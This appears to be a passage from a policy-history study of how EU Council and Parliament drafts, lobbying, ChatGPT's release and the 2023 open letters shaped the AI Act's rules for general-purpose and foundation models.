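| | Slovenia, November 2021 | France, May 2022 | Czech Republic, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer have duties? | No | Yes, if high-risk use is possible | Yes, but only once the Commission has specified them |
| Who sets the details? | Nobody | The Act itself | The Commission, by implementing act |
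| Can the developer opt out? | No need | Yes, by excluding high-risk uses | Yes, in the same way |
| What must it do about misuse after opting out? | Nothing | Act on "statistically significant trends" | Take "necessary and proportionate" measures |
| Are small firms exempt? | No need | Yes | Yes, but larger companies may not use them as a front |

The Council of the EU's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (19 October 2022) added fines, omitted by mistake from the September draft, for general-purpose AI providers that broke the rules. It also let these providers join supervised trial schemes and adopt voluntary codes of conduct. The planned European AI Board was given the task of supporting investigations into "risks of systemic nature" from AI systems, so such language was in a Council draft six weeks before ChatGPT's release. This provision was very different from the final Act's category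 of systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the developers of the most capable models.

The general approach kept the implementing act. The Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022) explains that this method would let member states "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2022) objected that such a central question should be settled in the legislative process, given what was at stake for companies. Bitkom had a point about legal certainty, because a developer reading the Council's text could tell that it would probably have duties, but not how demanding they would be.

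The Council settled this text before 25 November, the date on the document. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022) reported on 15 November that the Czech presidency had sent out its final version the previous Friday. On 18 November, Coreper unanimously agreed to pass the text to the ministers "without any changes". Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* treated the matter as decided that day. Germany attached a statement that supported the text but asked for improvements, referring to comments it had sent on 8 November, as the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022) records. OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days after the Coreper meeting, and the ministers voted to confirm the text on 6 December.

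Uuk writes that ChatGPT made the problem of general-purpose AI "politically impossible to ignore". That may be true of the public debate or of the Parliament, but 27 governments had already agreed, with no votes against, that the developers of these systems should have duties.

### What members of the Parliament tabled

The Parliament was also working on general-purpose AI in early 2022, but it was further from a decision. The first proposal came from Axel Voss, a German Christian democrat who was drafting the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion on the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, his first draft included a version of the definition of general-purpose AI that the institute recommended. Voss's colleagues on the committee responded with a long list of changes, which the European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022) dates to 24 March. By May, several of the Parliament's committees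 had suggested changes to the Council's article or offered their own approaches.

The two lead rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, published their own version of the Act, the European Parliament's *Draft Report* (2022), on 20 April, three weeks before the French reversal. The Parliament and the Council were both redrafting the Act that spring, so members of the Parliament could raise general-purpose AI without relying on the French text.

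A different proposal from 2022, made before ChatGPT's release, came closer to describing it. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reports on an amendment that would have made AI systems high-risk if their text or images could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". This would have covered GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E 2 because of what they produced, regardless of how customers used them. The amendment was the strictest proposal under discussion, but the Parliament left it out of its position of June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. That position instead contained Article 28b, a separate set of duties for foundation models.

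The Parliament's amendments had much less weight than the Council's text, because any member can table an amendment and the lead committees did not plan to vote until early 2023. The amendments are good evidence that an idea was available before ChatGPT, but weak evidence that the Parliament would have adopted it.

### Lobbying in 2022

OpenAI's staff first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, a month after the French draft. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, which Perrigo obtained, OpenAI was "concerned that general purpose AI systems would be included as high-risk systems". In September, the company sent officials at the Commission and the Council a seven-page paper. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, though others could use its capabilities for high-risk purposes. The company also asked lawmakers to drop the amendment on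 human-seeming text and images, and to rely on the Act's existing duties to label AI-generated content and tell people when they are dealing with a machine. OpenAI later said it wrote the paper at policymakers' request.

Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on companies that set out to use AI for a high-risk purpose, which was essentially the Slovenian solution. On 27 September, BSA (2022), a trade association for business software companies, and nine other industry associations published a joint statement urging the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI altogether. They argued that the proposals would overturn the Act's focus on risky uses, impose "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations" on low-risk AI, and harm open-source development.

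Ten civil society organisations replied in a letter on 25 October, the day governments were due to discuss the fourth Czech draft. Open Future's page *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) lists the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now among the signatories. They argued that providers should have duties before their systems reached the market, because only a handful of companies, all very well resourced, build such systems.

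The timing makes it hard to credit the industry campaign with the Czech decision to leave the details until later. The joint statement came out four days after the Czech draft. OpenAI's paper dates from the same month, and the presidency based its redraft on written comments that governments had to send by 2 September. Companies may well have influenced those comments in private, but the associations did not get what they asked for in public, since the Council kept its title on general-purpose AI. On 30 November, the day of ChatGPT's release, BusinessEurope (2022), the European employers' federation, was still objecting that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach".

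### Did an earlier event prompt the drafts?

If ChatGPT did not put general-purpose AI into the Act, GPT-3 is the most obvious earlier candidate. Both the Cambridge researchers and the Future of Life Institute named it in 2021. By May 2022, the institute could list several harms from such systems, including extremist content, leaks of personal data and a GPT-3 chatbot that told a person to commit suicide. These examples gave campaigners arguments, but they were not a focusing event. They came to light one by one over about two years, mostly through research papers and specialist articles, so the public and policymakers did not learn of them at the same time. GPT-3 had also been out for ten months when the Commission published a proposal with no rules for it.

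The image generators of 2022 drew much more public attention. Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI*, written before ChatGPT, introduces the subject with GPT-3 and the image generators DALL·E, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, whose pictures had been filling Twitter timelines. OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April 2022, about five weeks before the French draft, so image generators could have influenced that draft.

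The wording of the French definition fits less well with DALL·E 2 as an influence. It lists image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation as examples of what a general-purpose system does, but omits generating still images, which DALL·E 2 was famous for. France had taken the list almost word for word from the Slovenian recital of November 2021, and governments had been discussing the Slovenian draft since January 2022, well before DALL·E 2.

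Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, came out in August 2022. The next Council draft on general-purpose AI replaced duties written into the law with a promise of later rules. If image generators had alarmed the governments, the duties would probably have become stricter or at least more definite. A minister or official may have mentioned image generators in a closed meeting, but in their published explanations the presidencies cited only legal clarity, fairness between companies and technical feasibility.

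Sabatier's coalition framework explains this period somewhat better than Kingdon's policy window does. By October 2022, ten industry associations and ten civil society groups had taken opposite sides on who should bear the duties, and no sudden event had prompted them. But two joint statements a month apart don't establish that either side was a lasting coalition. Neither side won before ChatGPT, because the Council had agreed to regulate the developers without deciding what they would have to do.

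## ChatGPT and the Parliament's rules for foundation models

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Parliament had not yet decided how to regulate general-purpose AI. Six and a half months later, on 14 June 2023, it adopted Article 28b, which put duties directly on the developers of foundation models, the large models that many applications are built on. ChatGPT clearly influenced the article, but several of the duties in it already had backers before the launch.

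ChatGPT's launch changed little at first. Agence Europe's *Artificial Intelligence, European Parliament continues its work on high-risk AI systems* describes a technical meeting on 26 January 2023 at which members worked on the criteria for high-risk systems and on supervised trial schemes. As late as February, Tudorache told Reuters that generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, was "not going to be covered" in any depth. *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, by Coulter and Mukherjee, also quotes him as saying, "I am more afraid of Big Brother than I am of the Terminator." On 12 February, Table.Media reported that the lead committees still planned to vote in March.

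### AI-written text as a high-risk use

On 6 February, Benifei and Tudorache circulated a new version of Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. According to PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Considers Amendments to AI Act*, the new list included AI-generated text that people could mistake for human writing. The developer of a text generator would have had to meet the same requirements as a company selling software to rank job applicants. Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, called the entry a "last-minute addition". Center for Data Innovation's *ChatGPT Amendment Shows the EU is Regulating by Outrage* (2023) treated it as a panicked response to a low-risk technology.

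The entry was almost ten months old, and OpenAI had lobbied against it in 2022. The rapporteurs, Tudorache and Benifei, had put it in the European Parliament's draft report of April 2022, together with deepfakes of real people, and justified both by their "potential for deception". In June 2022, Tudorache's group proposed exempting text that a person reviews and for which someone in the EU is legally liable or holds editorial responsibility. Benifei's group proposed exempting obviously artistic or fictional work.

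Tiulkanov (2023), in *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*, found both amendments on the Parliament's website and compared them with Euractiv's description of the February draft. That draft exempted text that a human had reviewed and for which a person or organisation was legally liable. The exemption closely matches Tudorache's wording from the previous June, so ChatGPT was not the source of the entry or its language.

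Tiulkanov also doubted that the entry would have covered ChatGPT, because people who type into a chatbot know that a machine is answering and can check the answer before they use it. This argument is convincing when people use the chat window, but less so when a company connects the same model to software that publishes articles automatically.

Voss said the entry would make many activities high-risk "that are not risky at all", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, thought it did too little because other general-purpose systems also presented risks, The European Conservative reported.

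By the end of April, the entry was gone. Svenja Hahn, a liberal member who worked on the Act, told Reuters that people inside and outside the Parliament had wanted to ban ChatGPT or classify it as high-risk, and that the compromise did neither. ChatGPT's popularity may even have helped to remove the entry, because opponents could point to many harmless uses. Few people used text generators in 2022, but by January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

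### The March proposals

*Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* (Meyer, 2023) summarises the duties that the rapporteurs proposed on 14 March for general-purpose AI itself, whatever its use. Providers would have to let outsiders audit a system's performance, predictability, safety and interpretability (how well people can understand its workings). They would also have to document any risks they could not reduce and deal with bias in their training data. A company that substantially modified such a system would count as the provider of a high-risk system.

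ChatGPT is a much more likely cause of the proposals than GPT-4 or the pause letter. OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day as the proposals, and the letter came out eight days later, so neither can explain them. A week before the proposals, Volpicelli (2023) reported in *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* that the chatbot was sending European rulemakers "back to the drawing board". Two German members had also given ChatGPT-drafted speeches in the Parliament.

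The rapporteurs had not proposed anything like this in 2022. In their draft report, they opposed exempting any type of AI in advance, "including general purpose AI", but relied on the Act's ordinary rules. They would have let providers who could not meet those rules agree with their customers to share the responsibilities. Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists the amendments Tudorache backed in June 2022. Those to Articles 2 to 52 include a new article on the metaverse, but no definition of general-purpose AI and no duty for model developers. The closest to such a duty is Amendment 2033, which would have required the original provider of a high-risk system to give information to any company that took over its legal role. Parltrack also records Amendment 717 from the same month, a new recital about suppliers of general-purpose AI systems.

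In May 2022, the French presidency and the Future of Life Institute, both outside the Parliament, had already proposed duties similar to the March ones.

The rapporteurs defined general-purpose AI as a system "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. This closely follows a definition that also predates ChatGPT, from the 2021 Stanford University paper that introduced the term "foundation model".

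### The deal of late April

MEPs were due to confirm an agreement on 19 April, but spent the meeting on technical discussion of general-purpose AI and postponed the committee vote planned for 26 April. Euractiv (2023), in *MEPs close in on rules for general purpose AI, foundation models*, blamed the delay on ChatGPT's "meteoric rise". ChatGPT therefore probably sped up the rules for foundation models but delayed the Act as a whole.

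A revised text, circulated on 20 April, separated foundation models from general-purpose AI and set stricter rules for foundation models. The committee text quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* defines a foundation model almost exactly as the March text defined a general-purpose system, and the main change is from "system" to "model". ChatGPT is a system, a finished product that people use, while GPT-4 is a model that can power many products. The final Act also applies most of its general-purpose AI duties to models.

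The political groups reached a deal on 27 April. Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* reports one significant last-minute change in this area, a requirement that developers design generative models in accordance with EU law and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the retreat from high-risk rules for all general-purpose AI to lobbying. Members of the Parliament registered 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, the busiest month of the year, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each had four. Sarah Chander of the digital rights network EDRi complained that the new text was "much less broad" than the Parliament's earlier work. The timing is consistent with the lobbying explanation, but centre-right members also opposed the high-risk label, and it is hard to tell how much the companies added to that opposition. The companies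 did not get everything they wanted. Article 28b regulated the technology itself, although Microsoft had urged the Commission in March to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology".

The lead committees approved the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions (Wodecki, 2023, *EU AI Act Passes Key Vote, Adds Rules for Foundation Models*). Breaking the foundation-model rules could cost a provider up to €10 million or 2% of its annual turnover, whichever was higher, according to Digital Watch's *EU Parliament finalises text of AI Act ahead of key committee vote* (2023). The full Parliament voted 499 to 28 in favour in June, with 93 abstentions (GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, 2023).

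### Article 28b, duty by duty

Article 28b covered foundation models regardless of how their developers distributed them, as the law firm Goodwin (2023) pointed out. This was stricter than the draft of 15 February, which would have exempted open-source AI until someone charged for it, according to Inside Privacy's *A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act*. The adopted text still exempted many open-source components, but not foundation models.

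Berkman Klein Center's *The EU AI Act* summarises the main duties. In full, before putting a foundation model on the market, a provider had to:

1. identify and reduce foreseeable risks (to people's health and safety, their fundamental rights, the environment, democracy or the rule of law), involve independent experts, and document the risks that remained;
2. use only datasets under suitable governance, checking their sources and looking for bias;
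3. achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them;
4. reduce energy use, resource use and waste;
5. write technical documentation and clear instructions for companies building on the model;
6. set up a quality management system;
7. register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models also had to tell people that they were dealing with AI, build in adequate safeguards against output that would break EU law, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

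None of this made a foundation model high-risk in itself. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the high-risk rules would apply only if someone integrated the model directly into a high-risk system. In the recruitment example, OpenAI would have had to comply with Article 28b for GPT-3 even if nobody used it to rank job applicants. The recruitment company would have had to comply with the high-risk rules for its own product.

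Some of these elements had sponsors before ChatGPT, and some have no known sponsor from that period:

| Element | Sponsor before ChatGPT | In the final Act? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written text as a high-risk use | Both rapporteurs, April 2022 | No |
| A separate category for foundation models | None known in the Parliament, though the concept dates from 2021 | Yes, in articles, as "general-purpose AI models" |
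| Risk reduction and testing | France and the Future of Life Institute, May 2022 | Yes, in an article, but mainly for models with systemic risk |
| Information for companies building on the model | France, May 2022 | Yes, in an article, with an exemption for many open-source models |
| Lower energy use | None known for models | Only as an item of documentation in an annex |
| Registration of models in the EU database | None known | No |
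| Telling people they are dealing with AI | The Commission, April 2021 | Yes, in an article |
| Safeguards against unlawful output | None known | Not as a general duty |
| Copyright summary | None known | Yes, in an article, in a broader form |

Within days of the April deal, Coulter and Mukherjee interviewed four members of the Parliament and two other people close to the talks. They describe lawmakers hurrying to respond to the interest in generative AI that ChatGPT had set off. Their account is fairly strong evidence of ChatGPT's influence, since the interviews took place before anyone knew what would become of Article 28b. The wording of Article 28b is weaker evidence, because its most distinctive phrases come from the Stanford definition.

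### The copyright-disclosure duty

On 17 April 2023, Tudorache and Benifei proposed making companies disclose any copyrighted material used to train generative AI, according to four people present who spoke to Reuters. The same day, the dozen members drafting the Act published their reply to the pause letter. Members from several parties supported the disclosure duty but rejected a stricter proposal from Voss, who wanted companies to ask rights holders for permission before using their work.

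The duty was weaker by the committee vote in May, when the text required providers to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their use of copyrighted training data. A newspaper might learn from such a summary that a developer had used its archive, but not necessarily which articles. In the final Act, the summary covers all training content, whether or not it is under copyright. Uuk notes that even providers of open-source models must publish one. The final Act also requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets rights holders opt out of much commercial data mining, though an opt-out is hard to enforce if nobody knows what a developer has copied.

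The copyright duty passes most of the tests for an event's influence. No one is known to have sponsored it before ChatGPT, it entered the Parliament's text while the committees were still drafting, and it became part of an article in the final law. It is harder to tell which event prompted it, because Getty Images was also suing over the use of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, and critics were attacking OpenAI for refusing to describe its training data. The duty was probably a response to generative AI in general, with ChatGPT drawing much of the public attention. The available accounts don't show which rights holders, if any, asked the rapporteurs for it.

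The duty survived strong opposition during the trilogues. Microsoft called it "disproportionate and burdensome", Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Meta argued that the AI Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright". Many models scored especially badly on disclosing copyrighted data in a Stanford study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, so the rule would have required a real change in practice.

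### A blind spot or a known gap?

Tudorache said that ChatGPT had revealed a "blind spot" in EU policymaking, Deccan Herald reported in December 2023. Uuk, writing in July 2026, says the gap was already known and the launch made it impossible to ignore. According to his biography, he helped shape the Act's rules on general-purpose AI and systemic risk, so an account in which experts spotted the problem early also reflects well on him. In July 2023, his employer, the Future of Life Institute (2023), praised the Parliament's text for placing most of the responsibility on the builders of general-purpose AI.

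Tudorache's remark describes the 2021 proposal accurately and fits his own record. According to the Deccan Herald article, he had also argued before ChatGPT that the law must cover these models. The draft report of April 2022 partly supports this, since it opposed exempting general-purpose AI. But his known proposals from 2022 contain no rules for these models comparable to the duties in Article 28b. His statement in February 2023 that the Act would not cover generative AI in depth is better evidence, because it came early and does not flatter him.

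Uuk's argument is stronger as an account of the wider debate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who advised the Commission, says that he returned 20 pages of comments on an early draft and that the draft's high-risk list left out most AI systems. In late 2023, the Council of the EU (2023) told governments that its approach and the Parliament's seemed to have "the same concerns and objectives", although only the Parliament had put requirements for foundation models directly into the legal text.

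The two accounts are compatible. Experts and governments knew about the gap, but the Parliament's lead negotiators did not treat it as urgent until early 2023. This looks like Kingdon's policy window for the duties that France or campaigners had already proposed. Kingdon's idea fits the copyright duty less well, because nobody is known to have had that proposal ready.

More than two months after ChatGPT's launch, Tudorache still did not plan detailed rules, so the launch alone was not enough to prompt them. Between his February remark and the April deal, ChatGPT grew more popular, competing products appeared, and pressure came from outside the Parliament.

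### Did haste produce poor rules?

Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* discusses an interview with Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's proposal. Mazzini blamed the rules for foundation models on "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios" after ChatGPT. He thought lawmakers wanted to act at once when they should have started a separate, more careful process. Mazzini knows the law extremely well, but he is defending a proposal that lacked such rules.

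Parts of Article 28b support his criticism. Members worked out the copyright rule and the other details for generative AI in eleven days, and the duty to prevent unlawful output was very vague. A language model can produce an almost unlimited range of text, and the article did not define how many failures would make a provider's safeguards inadequate. The Berkman Klein Center raised a similar concern about the broader risk duties, which left providers to work out how to meet goals such as protecting democracy in practice. More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens and Airbus, warned in an open letter that the costs could drive AI companies out of Europe.

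The rest of the article owes less to haste. The rapporteurs had proposed audits, risk documentation and bias checks six weeks before the deal, and others had proposed similar duties the year before. The Parliament also told providers of ordinary high-risk systems to consider democracy and the rule of law, so it did not invent those broad goals for chatbots. Silicon Continent, a harsh critic of the Act, acknowledges that many of the Act's other flaws predate the rush over general-purpose AI.

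The outcome of the trilogues also suggests that drafting speed was a poor guide to quality. Members added the duty on unlawful output and the copyright duty within days of each other, but negotiators later dropped the first as a general duty and broadened the second. The negotiators had six months to revise the Parliament's text, so the April rush cannot fully explain problems in the final law.

### If ChatGPT had come a year later

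If OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2023, a year later than it did, the committees would probably have voted in March 2023, as planned, and the full Parliament later that spring. The Parliament's work from 2022 is the best guide to what it would have adopted, because ChatGPT may have influenced even the drafts of early February 2023.

Without ChatGPT, the Parliament's text would very likely still have covered general-purpose AI in some form. Voss had proposed a definition in early 2022, the rapporteurs opposed an exemption, and the Council already had rules that the Parliament would have had to respond to in trilogue. The Parliament would most likely have added a duty to give information to companies building on a system, and perhaps some high-risk requirements for developers. It is much less likely that it would have created a separate set of duties for every foundation model.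 The entry for AI-written text might well have survived, since both rapporteurs supported it and fewer people would have seen how many ordinary uses it could cover.

Without ChatGPT, the Parliament's text would probably have lacked the copyright duty. This is less certain, because image generators and the lawsuits over them would still have existed, and another company might have released a popular chatbot built on the same technology.

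When ChatGPT appeared, the negotiators would have been a week from their final trilogue, or might already have finished. The Parliament's position would have had no detailed rules for foundation models, so the negotiators would probably have fallen back on the Council's plan to let the Commission set the requirements later. The Berkman Klein Center asked of the actual timing, "how often can we count on such fortunate timing". The Commission could still have written its requirements with ChatGPT in mind, but the Parliament would have had much less say in them.

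## The open letters of 2023

An open letter puts its demands in writing, so it is easier to compare with a legal text than a product launch is. Four prominent letters appeared between March and June 2023, while the Parliament was settling its position on general-purpose AI or had just adopted it. Two were about the AI Act, one from critical researchers and one from European executives. The two most famous, on pausing AI development and on the risk of extinction, did not mention the Act.

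### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, but news coverage came about a week later. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and by 5 May there were 27,565. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They also made less famous requests of policymakers: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to help people recognise synthetic content, outside audits and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

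On 12 April, the Future of Life Institute followed its open letter with *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which made seven recommendations. The institute acknowledged that the draft AI Act already contained some similar measures, including checks on high-risk systems before sale, a European AI Board, and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Its boldest recommendation, which was in no EU draft, was that governments should let companies use large amounts of specialised computing power only after a comprehensive risk assessment.

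Before the letter appeared, the rapporteurs had proposed outside audits and risk documentation for general-purpose AI on 14 March. The next known draft, of 20 April, set stricter rules for foundation models. The timing suggests that the letter may have had an effect, but the wording provides little evidence of one, because the letter never uses the term "foundation model". Special treatment for general-purpose AI was also already under discussion. On 31 March, *General Purpose AI* (Muller, 2023) described proposals that ranged from leaving such systems out of the Act to giving them a separate status.

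The letter does not explain the copyright-disclosure duty either. Neither the letter nor the seven recommendations included such a duty, even though one signatory was the head of Getty Images, which was suing over the training of Stable Diffusion.

### The negotiators' reply

Twelve members of the Parliament who were working on the Act, including both rapporteurs, replied on 17 April. They came from five political groups. In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (Tudorache, Benifei, Voss and colleagues, 2023), they endorsed what they described as the letter's core message, that the rapid progress of AI called for "significant political attention". A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post quotes the last word as "action", which would have been a larger concession.

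The members rejected some of the letter's "more alarmist statements". They noted the proposed moratorium but did not support it, and only invited other countries to show restraint. They also asked Commission President von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a world summit on AI.

Their one promise about the Act was "a set of rules specifically tailored to foundation models", meant to steer the development of "very powerful" AI. Within three days, the draft of 20 April gave foundation models their own rules. Article 28b applied to all foundation models, however powerful, and separate rules for the most powerful ones took much longer. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, negotiators were considering a top tier for "very capable foundation models" by October, and the final Act has extra duties for models with systemic risk.

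The reply is weak evidence that the letter prompted those rules. The members wrote that public access to powerful AI and its fast improvement had made them reflect on their work, and they mentioned the letter only after that, even though they had an obvious reason to flatter the signatories. Coulter and Mukherjee do list the letter among the pressures on lawmakers that spring. It may have made the promise more public, and so harder to abandon, but the rapporteurs had proposed duties for general-purpose AI before the letter existed.

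Max Tegmark, the institute's president, was untroubled by the charge of alarmism, telling Reuters, "They can think whatever they want as long as they do the right thing." He said a key goal had been to "mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation", and by that standard the letter worked.

### The brief against an exemption

In mid-April, a group of researchers critical of the AI industry published a brief about the Act itself, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023). They argued that lawmakers should not exempt the developers of general-purpose AI. The Mozilla Foundation, where one of them worked, counted 57 signatories, both institutions and individuals.

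The researchers wanted the Act to define general-purpose AI broadly, because a law written around chatbots would miss other adaptable systems, such as a statistical model that one customer could use to predict health risks and another to allocate welfare benefits. They argued that some harms originate in the model, so the company that builds an application on it cannot fix them. If a model has memorised private medical records, for example, every product built on it may reveal them. The researchers therefore wanted developers to have duties from data collection onward.

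They also criticized the Council's opt-out for developers who excluded high-risk uses, comparing it to privacy notices, which companies publish and hardly anyone reads. They warned against relying on a few narrow benchmarks to evaluate models, and asked for wide consultation on better methods.

Most of what the researchers wanted already had support in a draft. They praised the Council's definition, and both the Council and the Parliament's rapporteurs had proposed duties for developers. The duties the rapporteurs proposed would have applied however a system was used, so developers could not have avoided them with a disclaimer. The Parliament's next draft kept that approach but was narrower than the researchers wanted. It counted a model as a foundation model only if it was trained on "broad data at scale", so a model trained only on hospital records would probably not have qualified.

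Sarah Myers West, who helped lead the work on the brief, thought the attention ChatGPT brought to generative AI had given the issue "greater visibility", according to NBC Washington's *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge*. But she pointed out that the exemption would have covered many kinds of AI before then.

### The extinction statement and von der Leyen's speech

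On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 people signed it. They included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

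The statement asked for no law, institution or duty, so no clause of the Act can match it. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the aim was to "open up discussion" of the most severe risks. The Parliament's lead committees had approved Article 28b nineteen days before the statement appeared.

In a speech to the Parliament on 13 September, Commission President von der Leyen (2023) quoted the statement in full to illustrate the "very real threats" from AI. She proposed a global panel on the risks and benefits of AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. She also promised to open Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups.

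Von der Leyen called the Act "already a blueprint for the whole world" and asked only that lawmakers adopt it "as soon as possible". She did not suggest any changes, so the speech is evidence that she was paying attention and perhaps that she wanted the Act passed quickly. The closest thing in the final Act to the panel she proposed is a scientific panel that can alert the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to risky models. The match is poor because this panel helps enforce one law in Europe and does not advise the world's governments.

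### The executives' letter

On 30 June, sixteen days after the Parliament's vote, more than 150 executives asked the EU to revise the text (Fortune, 2023). The signatories included the heads of Siemens and Renault, the three founders of the French AI company Mistral, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* objected that the Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases".

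The executives accepted in their letter that safety testing before release, labels for AI-generated content and a duty of care in developing models "must be enforced". But they wanted the law to contain only broad principles, with an EU body of experts to apply and adapt them as the technology changed. They also wanted a binding framework with the United States. Krempl and Hahn, in *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*, understood them to be saying that self-regulation was enough, which is a more extreme position than the one in the letter.

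The Council's text already left the details until later. Bitkom criticised this in 2022, but its former president signed a letter that asked for something similar. Tudorache blamed the "aggressive lobby of a few" for misleading serious companies. He also said the draft required transparency and "nothing else", but Article 28b contained other duties.

The final Act partly resembles what the executives wanted. It leaves much of the detail to codes of practice, which the Commission can approve, as Springlex's *Article 56 Codes of practice* sets out. But its articles still impose duties on model providers, which Mondaq lists as technical documentation, summaries of training data, compliance with copyright law, and information for regulators and customers. Even without the letter, a compromise between the Parliament's detailed duties and the Council's plan for later rules would probably have looked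 much like this.

### Which demands reached the Act

| Letter | Demand | Already in a draft? | Outcome in the final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | A pause or moratorium on training | No | Not met |
| Pause letter | Regulators dedicated to AI | Yes, as an AI Board | Partly met, through the Board and an AI Office inside the Commission |
| Pause letter | Tracking of capable systems and computing power | No | Partly met: providers must report models above a compute threshold |
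| Pause letter | Outside audits and certification | Yes, for some high-risk systems; the March proposals added audits of general-purpose AI | Not met for general-purpose models |
| Pause letter | Watermarks for synthetic content | Yes, in the weaker form of deepfake labels | Met |
| Pause letter | Liability for harm | No | Not met |
| Researchers' brief | Duties for the original developers | Yes, in the Council's text and the March proposals | Met |
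| Researchers' brief | No opt-out through a disclaimer | Yes, in the March proposals | Met for models |
| Researchers' brief | A broad definition | Yes, in the Council's text | Partly met |
| Researchers' brief | Broad evaluation and wide consultation | No | Partly met: civil society may help with codes of practice |
| Extinction statement | None | Not applicable | Nothing to test |
| Executives' letter | Broad principles only | Partly: the Council left the details to the Commission | Partly met: duties remain, but codes supply much of the detail |
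| Executives' letter | An EU expert body to apply them | Yes, as the Parliament's AI Office | Partly met |
| Executives' letter | Safety testing before release | Yes, in Article 28b | Partly met: mainly for models with systemic risk |
| Executives' letter | A binding transatlantic framework | No | Not met |

Lawmakers fully met three demands, all of which had already appeared in a draft in some form. Watermarking also had unusually wide support. The executives accepted labels for AI-generated content, and some of the pause letter's harshest critics also supported them. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors as saying they had proposed the idea in 2021, in a paper on the dangers of language models known as "Stochastic Parrots".

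Tracking computing power is the most interesting case of possible influence by the pause letter, because no draft of the Act included it before the letter. Under the final Act, providers must notify the Commission if their model meets the systemic-risk test for high-impact capabilities, as Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* explains. This only loosely matches what the institute wanted, which was for governments to monitor data centres and control access to chips. Researchers had also suggested in 2021 that the EU's database might one day record training compute, so the idea predates the letter.

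### Letters as events and as lobbying

None of the four letters is a focusing event by Birkland's definition. A letter can publicise a harm but does not cause one, and its organisers choose the date. Three of the letters also came at least partly from people long involved in the dispute over general-purpose AI. The extinction statement is the exception, since it contained no demand about any law.

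The Future of Life Institute had lobbied on the Act since August 2021, and its policy director, Mark Brakel, signed the pause letter. Its requests to the trilogue negotiators that July were very different from the letter. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, cited recent warnings about advanced AI as a reason for a strong law, but did not ask for a pause or for limits on computing power. They asked negotiators to:

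- extend the duties in Article 28b to all general-purpose AI;
- delete the Council's opt-out;
- require an outside body to assess general-purpose systems;
- make providers check who their customers are and how they use the system.

The final Act has no opt-out of this kind for models, but it does not require outside assessments or customer checks for them. The institute had also asked for outside assessments in May 2022, before its famous open letter. It failed to get them both times, which suggests that public attention gave it little extra bargaining power on that point. One phrase in its July paper, "systemic risks to society as a whole", is close to language in the final Act, but Brakel and Uuk cited the Digital Services Act, an earlier EU law on online platforms, as a model for covering such risks.

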